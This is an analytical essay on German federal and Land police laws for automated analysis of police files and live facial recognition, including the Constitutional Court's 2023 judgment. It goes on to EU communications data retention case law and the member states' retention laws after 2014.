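The 16 German Länder are useful to compare because they share a constitution, are bound by the same EU law and in several cases buy the same software, yet each parliament writes its own police law. The Bundestag writes the laws for the federal police forces. The AI Act's option for member states to permit police use of live facial recognition is therefore open to 17 legislatures in Germany, and Hesse used it almost two years before the Bundestag did.

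### Preventing danger and prosecuting crime

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the Länder to legislate on anything it does not assign to the federation. It assigns criminal procedure to the federation but leaves general policing to the Länder, partly because the Nazi state had centralised the police. The federation has a few policing tasks, such as guarding borders and railways and, since 2006, countering international terrorism.

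The same officer may therefore work under two laws in one case. If a detective in Frankfurt hears that two men plan to rob a jeweller, Hesse's police law determines what she may do to prevent it. Once they have robbed him, a prosecutor takes charge and the federal Code of Criminal Procedure applies. If the men run into the main station, they enter the jurisdiction of the federal police, who work under a third law.

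The distinction between averting danger and prosecuting crime matters for surveillance AI because one database or camera can serve both purposes. A Land can let its police use live facial recognition to find a kidnapped child, but not to find a robber only to prosecute him.

### How an analysis platform joins police files

Police forces keep wanted lists, case files, telephone records and the contents of seized phones in separate systems. An analysis platform connects these systems, matches entries that seem to concern the same person, vehicle or address, and displays the links between them. Hesse has run such a platform, hessenDATA, since 2017. It uses Gotham, a product of the American company Palantir.

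Suppose police suspect a man of planning an attack. An officer enters his name, and the platform shows a car he once borrowed. The car's owner is listed as the victim in an old burglary file, and her number is in another suspect's phone. An officer could find all this by hand, but would need several logins and a reason to look in the burglary file.

The number of people involved grows quickly with each step from the suspect. If everyone in the files has links to 20 others and none of these links overlap, one step reaches 20 people, two steps reach 400 and three reach 8,000. Most of them will be witnesses, victims, neighbours or people who once reported a theft.

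North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria also bought Palantir's software. Bavaria's 2022 contract allowed other Länder to join without holding their own tender, and Baden-Württemberg did so in 2025.

### The judgment of February 2023

On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court found Hesse's and Hamburg's provisions on automated analysis unconstitutional. Five people had challenged Hesse's provision and six had challenged Hamburg's (Federal Constitutional Court, 2023). *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis* (Brodowski, 2024) attributes the complaint to a non-governmental organisation.

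The Federal Constitutional Court's English summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), explains why analysing files that police already hold still interferes with people's rights. One reason is that police first obtained the data for a particular purpose, perhaps by tapping a phone. They may use it for another purpose only if the new case is serious enough that the law could have allowed them to collect the data afresh. A platform that mixes all the files makes this rule hard to follow, because officers may no longer know how each item was obtained.

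The analysis is also an intrusion in its own right. By combining items that reveal little separately, the software can produce something close to a full profile of a person. The judges held that the seriousness of this depends on several features that legislators can control:

- **Data.** The intrusion grows with the amount and sensitivity of the data, and with the number of people in it who have given police no reason for suspicion.
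- **Method.** A search for one licence plate intrudes less than software that looks for statistical anomalies or rates how dangerous people are.
- **Errors.** A method is more intrusive if it is more likely to be wrong or to discriminate, or if officers cannot retrace how it arrived at a link.

Police need stronger grounds the more a law permits them to do. The Court's central standard is an identifiable danger, which means specific facts point to a foreseeable kind of harm and to the people who may cause it, even if the harm is not yet imminent.

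| What the law permits | What the analysis must protect | Grounds police need |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data and open-ended methods | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | An identifiable danger |
| A less serious intrusion | Interests of at least considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
| A less serious intrusion | Particularly weighty interests | Something less than an identifiable danger may be enough |
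| Only what an officer could realistically find by hand, more slowly | The purpose for which police collected the data | Respect for that purpose may be enough |

Hesse and Hamburg had put almost no limits on the data or methods police could use, so their laws belonged in the first row. But they allowed police to run an analysis to prevent any offence on a long list after only a "case-by-case assessment". The list included preparatory offences, which may be far from causing any harm. The laws also counted gathering leads for future prosecutions as preventing crime, even when there was no danger.

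The judges rejected both of the Länder's defences. One was that unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible, but the judges said they had to assess what the law allowed, including what later software might do. This matters more now than in 2023, because a police force can add a far more capable AI model to an old platform without asking parliament for a new power.

Hessian police were also more careful than their law required. They ran an analysis only if they suspected that somebody had already committed a listed crime and expected similar ones to follow. The judges found that this practice still didn't require an identifiable danger. The line between investigating crimes and preventing them can also be thin, since these officers started from a past crime under a law meant to prevent future ones.

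The Court held that automated analysis can be constitutional and that it serves a legitimate aim, since police have to search ever larger amounts of data under time pressure. It ruled only on analysis to prevent crimes, because it found the complaints about analysis to avert an existing danger, the other ground in both laws, inadmissible. DW's headline, *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), therefore goes too far.

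### What the Länder changed afterwards

Hamburg's provision became void at once. Its police had never used it, so nothing changed in practice, though a later reform let them train AI software on personal data. Hesse's police used their platform thousands of times a year, and the judges let them continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under temporary conditions:

- Specific facts had to suggest that somebody had committed a particularly serious crime.
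- Police had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state.
- An officer had to explain in writing why the conditions were met and why the data were suitable.
- Police could not include data from phone tapping, undercover agents, searches of computers or similarly intrusive methods.

Hesse's parliament replaced the provision on 29 June 2023, three months before the deadline. The new version allows an analysis on three separate grounds. Singelnstein, a law professor who had also represented the complainants against Hesse's first version, challenged all three in a new constitutional complaint, *Verfassungsbeschwerdeschrift HSOG*.

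The ruling bound more than the two Länder in the case. In May 2023 the federal and regional data protection authorities reminded police forces and intelligence services of the ruling's requirements in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten* (2023). Bavaria had bought its platform before it had a specific law for it and added one in 2024. Baden-Württemberg also bought its software before creating a legal basis, even though the judgment had already been issued. Its police signed a five-year contract worth about €25 million in March 2025, and its parliament created the legal basis that November, when a refusal would have meant paying for software the police could not use.

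### Faces in Frankfurt, movements in Mannheim

Hesse's parliament allowed live facial recognition in December 2024, and police switched it on in the district around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. They may use it to look for missing people and for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent terrorist attacks, normally with a judge's order. Hesse's law doesn't include the AI Act's exception for suspects because prosecution is a federal matter.

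The district is better known for its open drug trade. In June 2026 the city and the Land announced a new police station, the use of AI and a drug-testing service, according to ntv's *Sofortprogramm soll Frankfurter Bahnhofsviertel helfen* (2026). The purposes for which Hessian police may scan faces live do not include finding drug dealers. Residents who expect the cameras to clear the street of dealers may therefore be disappointed, and politicians may come under pressure to expand those purposes.

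Frankfurt's results may be hard to judge from the reports that the AI Act requires, because the Commission's yearly report uses data aggregated by each member state, and a German total would combine Hesse's searches with those of the federal police. The best-known German figures come from a federal trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, in which about 300 volunteers put their faces on a watchlist. The interior ministry reported that the system found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of passers-by. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, objected that the 80% came from combining three products and that each did worse alone.

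About 90,000 people used the station each day, so an error rate of 0.1% with a list of 300 people means about 90 false alerts a day. If false alerts grow in proportion to the list, a search for one missing child would produce a false alert about every three days, while a list of 1,000 suspects would produce 300 a day. Hesse's narrow purposes therefore limit errors as well as intrusion, as long as each order names few people.

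Other Länder chose software that analyses movements instead of faces. Mannheim, in Baden-Württemberg, has tested it since 2018. The program reduces people on video to stick figures and alerts an officer when it detects a blow, a kick or a fall. Hamburg tried it on a square near its main station in 2023. Like the software that France tested at the 2024 Olympics, the program falls outside the AI Act's ban on live identification. In Mannheim, it has mistaken hugs for fights.

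Saxony's police went furthest with facial recognition before the AI Act's ban applied. Near the Polish border, they used a system called PerIS that photographed drivers and number plates and could compare faces within seconds. Prosecutors in Berlin borrowed it for their own investigations, so residents of a Land without such a system could still have their faces searched.

| Land | Automated analysis of police files | Video in public places |
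|---|---|---|
| Hesse | In use since 2017, under a law of 2018 that parliament rewrote in 2023 | Live facial recognition since 2025 |
| Hamburg | Never used under the law that the Court struck down | Behaviour detection |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | In use, with a specific legal basis since 2022 | Not compared here |
| Bavaria | In use, with a specific legal basis since 2024 | Not compared here |
| Baden-Württemberg | Contract and law in 2025 | Behaviour detection since 2018 |
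| Berlin | Law of December 2025 | Behaviour detection, under the same law |

### The federal bill and the Länder's objection

The federal government has tried twice to give its own forces and all prosecutors similar powers. A first package failed in the Bundesrat in 2024, where Länder led by the Christian Democrats considered its surveillance powers too weak. The next government presented a new package in late April 2026 (Köver 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). Its three bills would amend the Code of Criminal Procedure and the laws on the Federal Criminal Police Office and the federal police. They are separate from the federal police reform that the Bundestag passed in September.

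The main provisions of the bill on criminal procedure are section 98d, which would let investigators compare a suspect's face or voice with publicly accessible online material, and section 98e, which would let them analyse police files automatically. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the provisions for their low thresholds and for not requiring a judge's order. She also argues that platforms such as Gotham increasingly influence which patterns look suspicious, and thus which investigations follow.

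Section 98e applies only to data that police have already merged for an analysis platform. The Länder regulate this merging, so their police laws would determine how far prosecutors could use the federal power. Two Bundesrat committees objected to this in the *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) of 1 June. The table applies their argument to a gang that distributes images of child abuse.

| Situation in the Land | Could prosecutors use the platform? |
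|---|---|
| It has a law on analysis, and police merged the files to avert a danger | Yes, they could continue the analysis after the danger had passed |
| It has a law on analysis, but there was no such danger when the crime came to light | No |
| It has no law on analysis | No |

The legal affairs committee thought that the first situation would rarely arise outside terrorism cases. The interior committee added that nobody could tell what "merged" meant, since it might cover anything from a technical connection between two databases to a finished picture of a case. It also noted that the government had avoided the problem for its own forces, whose draft laws let them merge and analyse data under the same power.

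Both Bundesrat committees wanted to cut the link to Land law and have the federation grant a uniform power, although in 2021 the Bundesrat had told the EU to leave police use of AI to national law. These positions are consistent if the aim is to give police more freedom, because a common rule serves that aim only when it grants powers rather than limiting them.

The link would also protect regional choice, an effect the committees did not consider. If a Land's parliament had refused to let its police merge their files, that refusal would also apply in prosecutions. Without the link, the parliament could still decline to pay for the software, since each Land funds its own police, but a budget decision is easier to reverse than a statute.

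Several of the committees' other requests would also loosen the bill:

- Both wanted to turn the closed list of permitted analysis methods into a list of examples, to keep the law open to new technology. Under the 2023 judgment, limits on method are one of the main things that make an intrusion less serious, so this change would make the law harder to defend in court.
- The legal affairs committee wanted to drop the duty to notify people found in online searches, arguing that few would care to learn that police had found their Facebook profile.
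- It also wanted police to delete only the data that they hold themselves, because they cannot make a commercial provider delete its own.
- The interior committee proposed live facial recognition for prosecuting a long list of crimes. A court order could last six months at first, compared with one month in Sweden and 15 days in the Italian draft.

These were recommendations for the Bundesrat's session on 12 June, not its decisions, but they show what officials from the Länder's justice and interior ministries wanted. The finance committee had no objections.

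The request about deletion depends on a disputed reading of the AI Act. The legal affairs committee argued that providers must already follow strict EU rules. At a Bundestag hearing on 21 September, the vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, Martina Link, likewise welcomed the chance to use services such as the face search engine PimEyes. The police would then not have to collect the images themselves, which she said the AI Act forbids. Köver replies that the providers break the same rule. The Bundestag's research service and an expert opinion for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch both concluded that such searches are impossible without a database of the kind the Act bans.

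The ban covers AI that creates or expands such a database, so a police force that only queries an existing one can argue that the ban does not apply to it. The force would then comply with the ban's wording while paying for the kind of database the ban is meant to prevent.

Almost all the experts at the hearing who did not represent the police wanted changes, and some wanted the new powers dropped. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal college for public administration, called automated analysis probably the most powerful instrument legislators had had to decide on in 25 years. More than 167,000 people had signed a petition against the package by its first reading in July (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). On 20 October, the Bundestag's press service still described the analysis powers as planned (*Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*,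 2026).

### Laboratories, imitation or a common court

The Länder have tried different approaches, as the theory of policy experimentation requires, but have learned little from one another's results. Hesse had used its platform thousands of times a year before the Court ruled. A shared contract made it easy for Baden-Württemberg to buy the same product, and it did so without any published comparison of how many crimes the product had helped prevent or how many people it had wrongly linked to one.

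Legislators also copied one another's wording. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that the Hessian and Hamburg provisions were essentially the same, although Hamburg adopted its version about a year and a half later and under a different coalition. The fault in Hesse's law thus spread to a second Land before any court had examined it. This counts against the argument that separate laws confine a mistake to one Land.

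The Court did far more to limit these powers than the other Länder did. One judgment removed both faulty provisions and set the same test for all 16 parliaments. But it came more than four and a half years after Hesse had passed its law, and the police kept using the platform throughout. Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Berlin still passed laws on automated analysis after the judgment, which had shown them how to write one that might survive a constitutional challenge. The AI Act may have given parliaments similar guidance on live facial recognition.

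Elections can change police law quickly. The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats passed Berlin's law of December 2025. After the September 2026 election, the Social Democrats negotiated with the Left and the Greens instead. *Was außer Vergesellschaftung im Berliner Sondierungspapier steht* (Biselli, 2026) reports that the three parties agreed on a rough course for the police but left important questions open. A new majority could repeal the power to analyse files. But if the Bundestag adopts section 98e without the link to Land law, prosecutors in Berlin could still have the city's police files analysed.

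## Communications data retention: a common rule, its annulment and the national laws after it

The German police's analysis platforms can search only stored records, and telephone and internet companies hold some of the most revealing ones. From 2006 an EU directive required every member state to make these companies keep records of all their customers' communications for possible police use. Some parliaments and courts refused to accept this. The Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, and since then it has mostly dealt with governments that want more data stored than EU law allows.

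### A minimum and a maximum

The EU adopted Directive 2006/24/EC in March 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. According to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, companies had to store data for between six months and two years showing who contacted whom, when, for how long and with what kind of device, and where mobile phones were located. They did not have to record what people said or wrote. Each member state decided which authorities could see the data.

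The common rule required more retention in some states and less in others. Germany had no general retention and had to introduce at least six months of it, while Ireland, which already required three years for telephone records, had to reduce this to two. Supporters argued that records stored in one country could help solve crimes in another. In the worked example of two states, a compulsory minimum of surveillance makes sense only under that condition.

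Legislators based the directive on the treaty article on the internal market, now Article 114 TFEU, on the grounds that differing storage duties put unequal costs on telecoms companies. This let the Council decide by qualified majority, whereas the rules on police cooperation at the time required unanimity. Ireland and Slovakia voted against. Ireland then asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive, arguing that its real purpose was to fight crime. Ireland had its own three-year retention rule and was defending its veto over police matters, not its citizens' privacy. The Court dismissed the case in 2009, partly because the directive regulated what companies stored and left police access to the states.

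The German Bundestag asked the government in early 2005 to oppose compulsory data retention in EU negotiations. After an election that autumn, a new majority supported the directive, and Germany voted for it.

### What the records reveal without any content

Laws on retention distinguish four kinds of data:

- Subscriber data identify a customer, for example by the name and address on a phone contract.
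- An IP address is a number that an internet provider assigns to a connection. The provider may give the same number to somebody else the next day, so police need its log to find out who was using the number at a given second.
- Traffic data show who contacted whom, when, for how long and by what means.
- Location data show roughly where a phone was, usually from the mast it was connected to.

Suppose a woman calls a gynaecologist, then a pregnancy advice centre, then a clinic in another city. Two days later, her phone is near that clinic for a morning. Anyone with the traffic and location data can guess what happened without hearing the calls.

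The German politician Malte Spitz obtained six months of his own data from Deutsche Telekom and published them with the newspaper *Die Zeit* in 2011. The 35,830 records, nearly 200 a day, were enough to map his movements. Replacing names with codes gives little protection. In 2013 researchers led by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in the mobile phone records of 1.5 million customers.

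Retention laws also determine what data surveillance AI can analyse. An officer can read through one person's records, but if 10 million customers each produced as many as Spitz, companies would hold about 360 billion after six months, and only software could search them all. Such software could look for phones that are switched off at the same time before burglaries, or for people who contact the same journalist.

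### Three constitutional courts object

A national court cannot annul an EU directive, but it can strike down the national law that implements it. Before the Court of Justice annulled the data retention directive, three constitutional courts had struck down their national laws, each on different grounds.

| Court | Main ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, October 2009 | Storing everybody's data all the time turned an exception to privacy into the rule. The law was also vague about which data it covered | Parliament passed a new law in 2012, which the court struck down in 2014 |
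| Germany, March 2010 | Six months of storage could be constitutional, but the law lacked strict data security, narrow limits on access and openness towards the people affected | Companies had to delete the data. Parliament passed a new law in 2015 |
| Czechia, March 2011 | The law did not define clearly why police could have the data, did not limit access to serious crime, and had weak safeguards against abuse | Parliament passed a new law in 2012, which the court upheld in 2019 |

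Only the Romanian judges rejected the principle of general data retention, and so in effect the directive itself. The German and Czech judges left their parliaments room to pass new retention laws.

The Commission took legal action against states that lacked the retention laws the directive required. In 2012 it asked the Court of Justice to fine Germany about €315,000 for each day without a new law, and it dropped the case only after the directive was annulled. In 2013 the Court ordered Sweden to pay €3 million for implementing the directive late, partly because a minority in the Riksdag had used a constitutional right to postpone the bill for a year. The Court declared the directive invalid less than a year after the Swedish ruling.

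### Why the Court of Justice annulled the directive

The case, *Digital Rights Ireland*, combined questions from Ireland and Austria. In Ireland, a campaign group of that name had sued the government. In Austria, the government of the Land of Carinthia and more than 11,000 people had gone to the constitutional court.

In their judgment of 8 April 2014 the judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retained data could help. They also held that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, because companies did not store content. But they found the interference particularly serious and saw too few limits on it:

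- Companies had to store the data of people with no connection to any crime, including those whose calls were covered by professional secrecy, such as lawyers and doctors.
- Each state could decide what counted as serious crime, and police did not need a court or independent body to approve their access.
- The range of six months to two years applied to every kind of data, however useful it was to investigators.
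- Companies could take cost into account when they decided how well to protect the data, and could keep them outside the EU.

The lack of rules on police access helped the directive survive Ireland's challenge in 2009, because it made the directive look like a market law, but it was also one of the reasons for the annulment in 2014. The legal basis that legislators had chosen let them require data storage but made it hard to limit how police used the data.

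### National laws after 2014

The annulment ended the duty to have a retention law but did not repeal existing national laws. Constitutional courts in Austria, Slovenia and Romania struck down their countries' laws within three months. Most other governments kept their laws or wrote new ones. Resistance to the common standard now came mainly from states that wanted more surveillance than it allowed.

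The Court of Justice could still review national laws because of the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The directive lets states make exceptions to fight crime or protect security, but only if they are necessary and proportionate. A national retention law is one of these exceptions, so it has to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The first case began in Sweden, where the phone company Tele2 Sverige told the regulator the day after the annulment that it would stop storing data. The regulator ordered it to continue. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which also covered a British law, the judges held that a state may not require companies to store everybody's traffic and location data to fight crime. A state may order targeted storage, limited for example to certain people or places, to fight serious crime.

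Governments replied that nobody can know in advance where a crime will happen or who will commit it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), named after a French digital rights group, the judges allowed more. States could order general storage to counter a serious threat to national security, and general storage of IP addresses to fight serious crime. They could also order companies to preserve data they already held, which is known as a quick freeze.

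The Court of Justice upheld the ban in two judgments of 2022. In the Irish case, Graham Dwyer, who had been convicted of murder in 2015, contested the phone data used at his trial. The Court again ruled out general retention to fight serious crime, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention*. The German case, *SpaceNet*, concerned the 2015 law, which required companies to store location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. The Court found that even data from these short periods could reveal a great deal about a person, and that the storage was still general.

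Dwyer's case shows that a person can win on the principle in Luxembourg and still get no practical remedy. The Court left national law to govern whether a trial may use unlawfully stored data, and the Irish courts upheld his conviction, so he stayed in prison.

The 2024 ruling loosened the rules on IP addresses. The case came from France, where copyright holders collect the IP addresses of people who share films illegally, and a public authority asks internet providers for the customers' names so it can warn them. The judges allowed general storage of IP addresses to fight ordinary offences, provided that companies keep the different kinds of data strictly apart. Police can then look up who used an address at a given moment, but cannot combine the records into a history of someone's browsing. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, points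 out that the full court heard the case, which is rare.

The resulting rules form what Mildebrath and González Vidal (2025), in *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, call a clear hierarchy of objectives.

| Data | Purpose | Storage that EU law permits |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | National security, under a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Everybody's, for a limited period that the state may renew, with review by a court or independent body |
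| Traffic and location data | Serious crime | Only targeted storage, or a quick freeze of existing data |
| IP addresses | Serious crime | Everybody's, for no longer than strictly necessary |
| IP addresses that companies keep strictly apart from other data | Any crime | Everybody's, for no longer than strictly necessary |
| Subscriber data | Any crime | Everybody's |

Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court's judges, would go further. In a September 2026 opinion on a Belgian law, he proposed extending the reasoning about IP addresses to traffic and location data. States could then order the storage of everybody's data for purposes beyond national security, if technical barriers kept the categories of data apart for the whole storage period, according to the CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). The opinion does not bind the judges,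 who began deliberating that month. If they follow it, the second row of the table will change, and privacy protection will depend heavily on whether regulators can check how phone companies build their databases.

### How the Court treated national security

Governments argued that the Court should not review retention laws that serve national security, because the treaties leave national security to them alone. The judges rejected this argument in 2020 in *La Quadrature du Net*, and on the same day in the British intelligence case, because retention laws place duties on private companies.

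After finding that EU law applied, the judges gave national security more weight than any other purpose. Terrorism or an attempt to destabilise the state can threaten society as a whole, so it can justify storing everybody's data, whereas a murder or a drug-trafficking ring cannot. In the Irish case, the Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The judges refused because crime is always present, so the exception would have become permanent.

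The hierarchy also applies to later use. Police may not investigate crime with data that companies stored for national security, because fighting crime is a less important purpose. Otherwise a government could declare a threat, have companies store everything and let police use the data in any criminal investigation.

In the 2020 judgment the Court also set conditions for surveillance AI that works on these data. According to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, a state may order companies to run an automated analysis of all their customers' traffic and location data only for national security and only for a limited time. An independent body must be able to review the decision, and the authorities must publish general information about the analysis. People must set specific, non-discriminatory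 criteria in advance and check each result. The judges contrasted such criteria with self-learning models. In a 2022 case on airline passenger data, they explained that by self-learning they meant systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, since officers may be unable to say why such a system picked out a particular passenger. It is less clear whether a neural network that stops learning before police start using it would meet the requirement.

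L. M. Landerer, a legal scholar whom Mildebrath and González Vidal cite, thinks France is "creatively exploiting" the exception, because the public prosecutor has affirmed a threat without interruption since 1994. France's highest administrative and criminal courts accepted this approach. French investigators of serious crime also seem able to freeze and use data that companies stored for national security, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's hierarchy.

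Many governments would prefer to remove the question from the Court. All 15 states that answered a Council survey in 2025 wanted national security to stay outside EU law, as it does under the AI Act. A new retention law could exclude national security, but legislators might also have to change the ePrivacy Directive. Mildebrath and González Vidal doubt that this would end international review, because the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, would still hear complaints.

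### Which states complied

Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, collected answers from all 27 member states for *The effect of Court of Justice of the European Union case-law* (2024). The report found that many states have changed their laws or are reviewing them because of the Court's rulings. Figures collected by Mildebrath and González Vidal show that the resulting laws still differ widely.

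| State | Storage duty in 2026 | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Slovenia | None | Police rely on data that companies keep for business, and on quick freezes |
| Ireland | Up to 12 months for telephone and internet traffic data | Needs a High Court order on national security grounds |
| Portugal | One year for IP addresses and basic identity data | Storage of traffic and location data needs a judge's approval first |
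| France | One to five years, depending on the data | Depends on a continuing threat to national security |
| Spain | 12 months for listed subscriber, traffic and location data | The 2007 law that implemented the annulled directive still applies |
| Poland | 12 months for listed subscriber, traffic and location data | Police access is not limited to serious crime |
| Italy | 24 months for telephone and 12 for internet traffic data | In effect 72 months, because investigators of terrorism and organised crime may go back that far |

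Italy's six-year retention period is three times the maximum in the annulled directive. A phone company cannot know which records a terrorism investigation will need, so it has to keep them all. Italy's data protection authority objected, but the Court of Cassation, the country's highest criminal court, has repeatedly upheld the rule because judges control access. The EU Court of Justice, however, treats storage and access as separate intrusions, so good control of access cannot make up for excessive storage.

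Other governments claim that their data storage is targeted. Some national authorities regard a limited storage period as enough, although the Court does not accept this. Belgium's 2022 law applies to judicial districts with at least three serious offences a year per 1,000 inhabitants, a threshold low enough to cover much of the country. EDRi calls the Belgian and Danish laws general retention "in disguise".

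Belgium has had three retention laws since the directive. Its constitutional court struck down the first in 2015 and the main parts of the second in 2021. In September 2026 Szpunar advised that the third also breaches EU law. His reasons were that it lets companies store a very broad range of data to protect against fraud and network threats, and that it lets them partly decide what to keep and for how long. Each law applied for years while people challenged it.

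French officials have sometimes said the conflict arises because judges do not understand police work. In 2023 the French Senate's law committee doubted this, because about 20 governments had explained their operational needs to the Court in its main retention cases.

### What police gain from retention

The strongest police argument for data retention concerns crimes that leave no other trace. If a platform reports an image of child abuse, the uploader's IP address may be the only lead. German providers keep IP addresses for a few days at most, according to a government bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (Bundesregierung, 2026). A quick freeze cannot help if the provider deleted the log before the report arrived. Europol and Eurojust also warned in 2025 that companies routinely delete traffic data before police ask for them, according to the briefing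 *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026).

Few figures exist on the results of data retention. Police who took part in a 2020 study for the European Commission could not give reliable numbers of cases that retained data had decided. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had shown with empirical data that retention was useful, but it had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be very important.

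There is better evidence on how long police need the data. When the Commission evaluated the directive in 2011, about 70% of the data police requested were no more than three months old, and about 90% no more than six. The 2020 study suggested that police usually requested data up to a year old where the law required storage, and three to six months old where it did not. Requests also depend on what data are available, so police in countries without a storage requirement may have needed older data but not asked because they knew it would be pointless. Neither set of figures supports keeping everyone's data for two years, or for Italy's six.

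The German Federal Criminal Police Office examined about 66,000 suspected cases of child abuse images. Storing IP addresses for 14 days would have let it trace about 85% of the cases to a connection, and storing them for 26 days about 90%, according to *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release from the German Pirate Party (Piratenpartei), which opposes retention. Extending storage from 26 days to three months could therefore add at most 10 percentage points, or about 6,600 cases. The police office and the government caution that the figures may not hold for other crimes, such as fraud that victims notice late.

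A 2026 study of 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 is the first academic work to find an effect on overall crime rates. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, crime fell only a year or more after states introduced retention, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police arrested more offenders. If that is right, the benefit comes from the same feeling of constant surveillance that the judges counted as a harm in 2014. Crime trends have many causes, so one study is weak evidence for storing the data of whole populations.

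### Germany's third attempt

In May 2026 the German government sent the Bundesrat a bill that would require internet providers to store everybody's IP addresses for three months. Kurmann (2026), in *Sicherheit versus Freiheit*, calls it Germany's third attempt at data retention. The government designed the bill to fit the 2024 ruling. Companies would not have to store call or location data, but prosecutors could order them to preserve it for up to three months if there are concrete signs of a sufficiently serious crime. A court could extend the order by three more months.

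The Bundesrat (2026) welcomed the bill as an essential contribution to internal security. Experts disagreed about it at a Bundestag hearing on 7 October (*Anhörung zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung im Strafverfahren*, 2026). The Piratenpartei reports that Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said the government had chosen the three-month retention period arbitrarily. Under the bill, police could find out who had used an IP address without asking a judge, and would need only an initial suspicion, even of an insult. The government has ruled out an expiry date and a separate evaluation. On 16 November, the Piratenpartei was still urging the Bundestag to reject the bill.

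Germany refused a common retention duty and is now adopting a narrower one of its own. The bill covers much less than the 2007 law that first implemented the directive because of the constitutional court's 2010 objections and the EU Court of Justice's case law.

### Work on a new common law

The Commission is considering another EU law on data retention. An expert group it set up in 2023 largely agreed that the EU needed common rules. The Commission then published a call for evidence, *Impact assessment on retention of data by service providers for criminal proceedings* (2025), on 21 May 2025 and ran a public consultation until 12 September, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*.

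According to a Council of the EU paper, the Commission planned to finish its impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and, if the results favoured a law, to propose one by mid-year. By July it had published neither the assessment nor a proposal, and no proposal is known to have followed by early December. González Vidal and Mildebrath report that at least one influential state, which they do not name, has reservations.

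Most governments want a directive with minimum rules and a storage period of about a year, never less than six months. The 15 states that answered the 2025 survey considered targeted storage insufficient. According to Agence Europe, some governments want the common period to be a minimum that each state may exceed. Going beyond that minimum would increase surveillance, whereas going beyond the minimum rules of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) increases protection. Such a rule would be looser than the 2006 directive, which set a maximum period.

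The Netherlands has had no general retention law since a court suspended its law in 2015, but it now vocally supports a new EU law. Telecoms companies complain about differing national rules, though they want governments to pay the costs. EDRi opposes a new law and wants the Commission to sue the states that break the existing rules.

### Who wrote the rule and who reviewed it

The directive spread surveillance and the case law that replaced it limited surveillance, although both are common rules, so uniformity cannot explain the difference. In 2005 and 2006 interior ministers wanted the data, the Commission drafted the law as a market measure, and the European Parliament agreed to it within three months of the proposal. Judges later set the limits by applying the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights in cases brought by campaigners, companies and a convicted murderer.

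Some of the surveillance would have existed without the directive. Ireland already had a longer storage period, and the many governments that kept their laws after 2014 evidently wanted them. The directive's effect is clearest in countries such as Germany, Austria and Sweden, where parliaments introduced retention because they were legally required to. Austria and Sweden did so only after the Court had found them in breach. The directive, which lasted eight years, was an instance of the single bad law in the earlier example.

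National variation helped to correct the mistake. Romanian judges reached the central objection more than four years before the Court of Justice did, and Irish and Austrian judges referred the case to it. But the Czech, French and Italian courts accepted storage that is hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings, so people in those countries depend on the common standard. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU*, an article on the case law, notes that three layers of review, by national courts, the Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, make clarity harder to achieve. These layers also give opponents of a law more than one place to challenge it.

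Non-compliance is the main problem for the view that judges contained the risk. Spain's law is still in force more than 12 years after the directive was annulled, and Italy stores data for longer than the directive allowed. Enforcement has also been uneven. The Commission asked for fines against states that stored too little, but the judgments against states that stored too much came from private disputes. The European Parliament asked the Commission in 2020 to take such states to court, and campaigners were still asking for this in 2025.

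The rulings have nevertheless changed much of the law. Austria and Slovenia have no storage duty, Ireland requires a court order, Portugal limits its duty mostly to IP addresses, and the German bill would exclude call and location data. Even France has to renew its justification regularly. Common rights have worked best where national judges were willing to apply them, and a state whose highest courts side with the government can resist the rulings for a decade.

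A new directive with a compulsory minimum would require companies in Austria and Slovenia to resume storing data that national courts stopped them from storing in 2014. The Court of Justice could annul the new directive too, but companies would already have stored the data by then. A parliament that wanted to prevent this would have to press its minister before the Council voted, as Austria's did over message scanning.

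## One law, different enforcement: police data and face searches

Member states have had to apply the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) since May 2018. It covers every police force that stores a suspect's photograph or searches recorded video for a face, so police, courts and regulators in all 27 states work from the same text. Few governments have opposed it openly. Where states fall short of it, they nearly always give police more freedom than it allows, often because they have kept an older law or habit.

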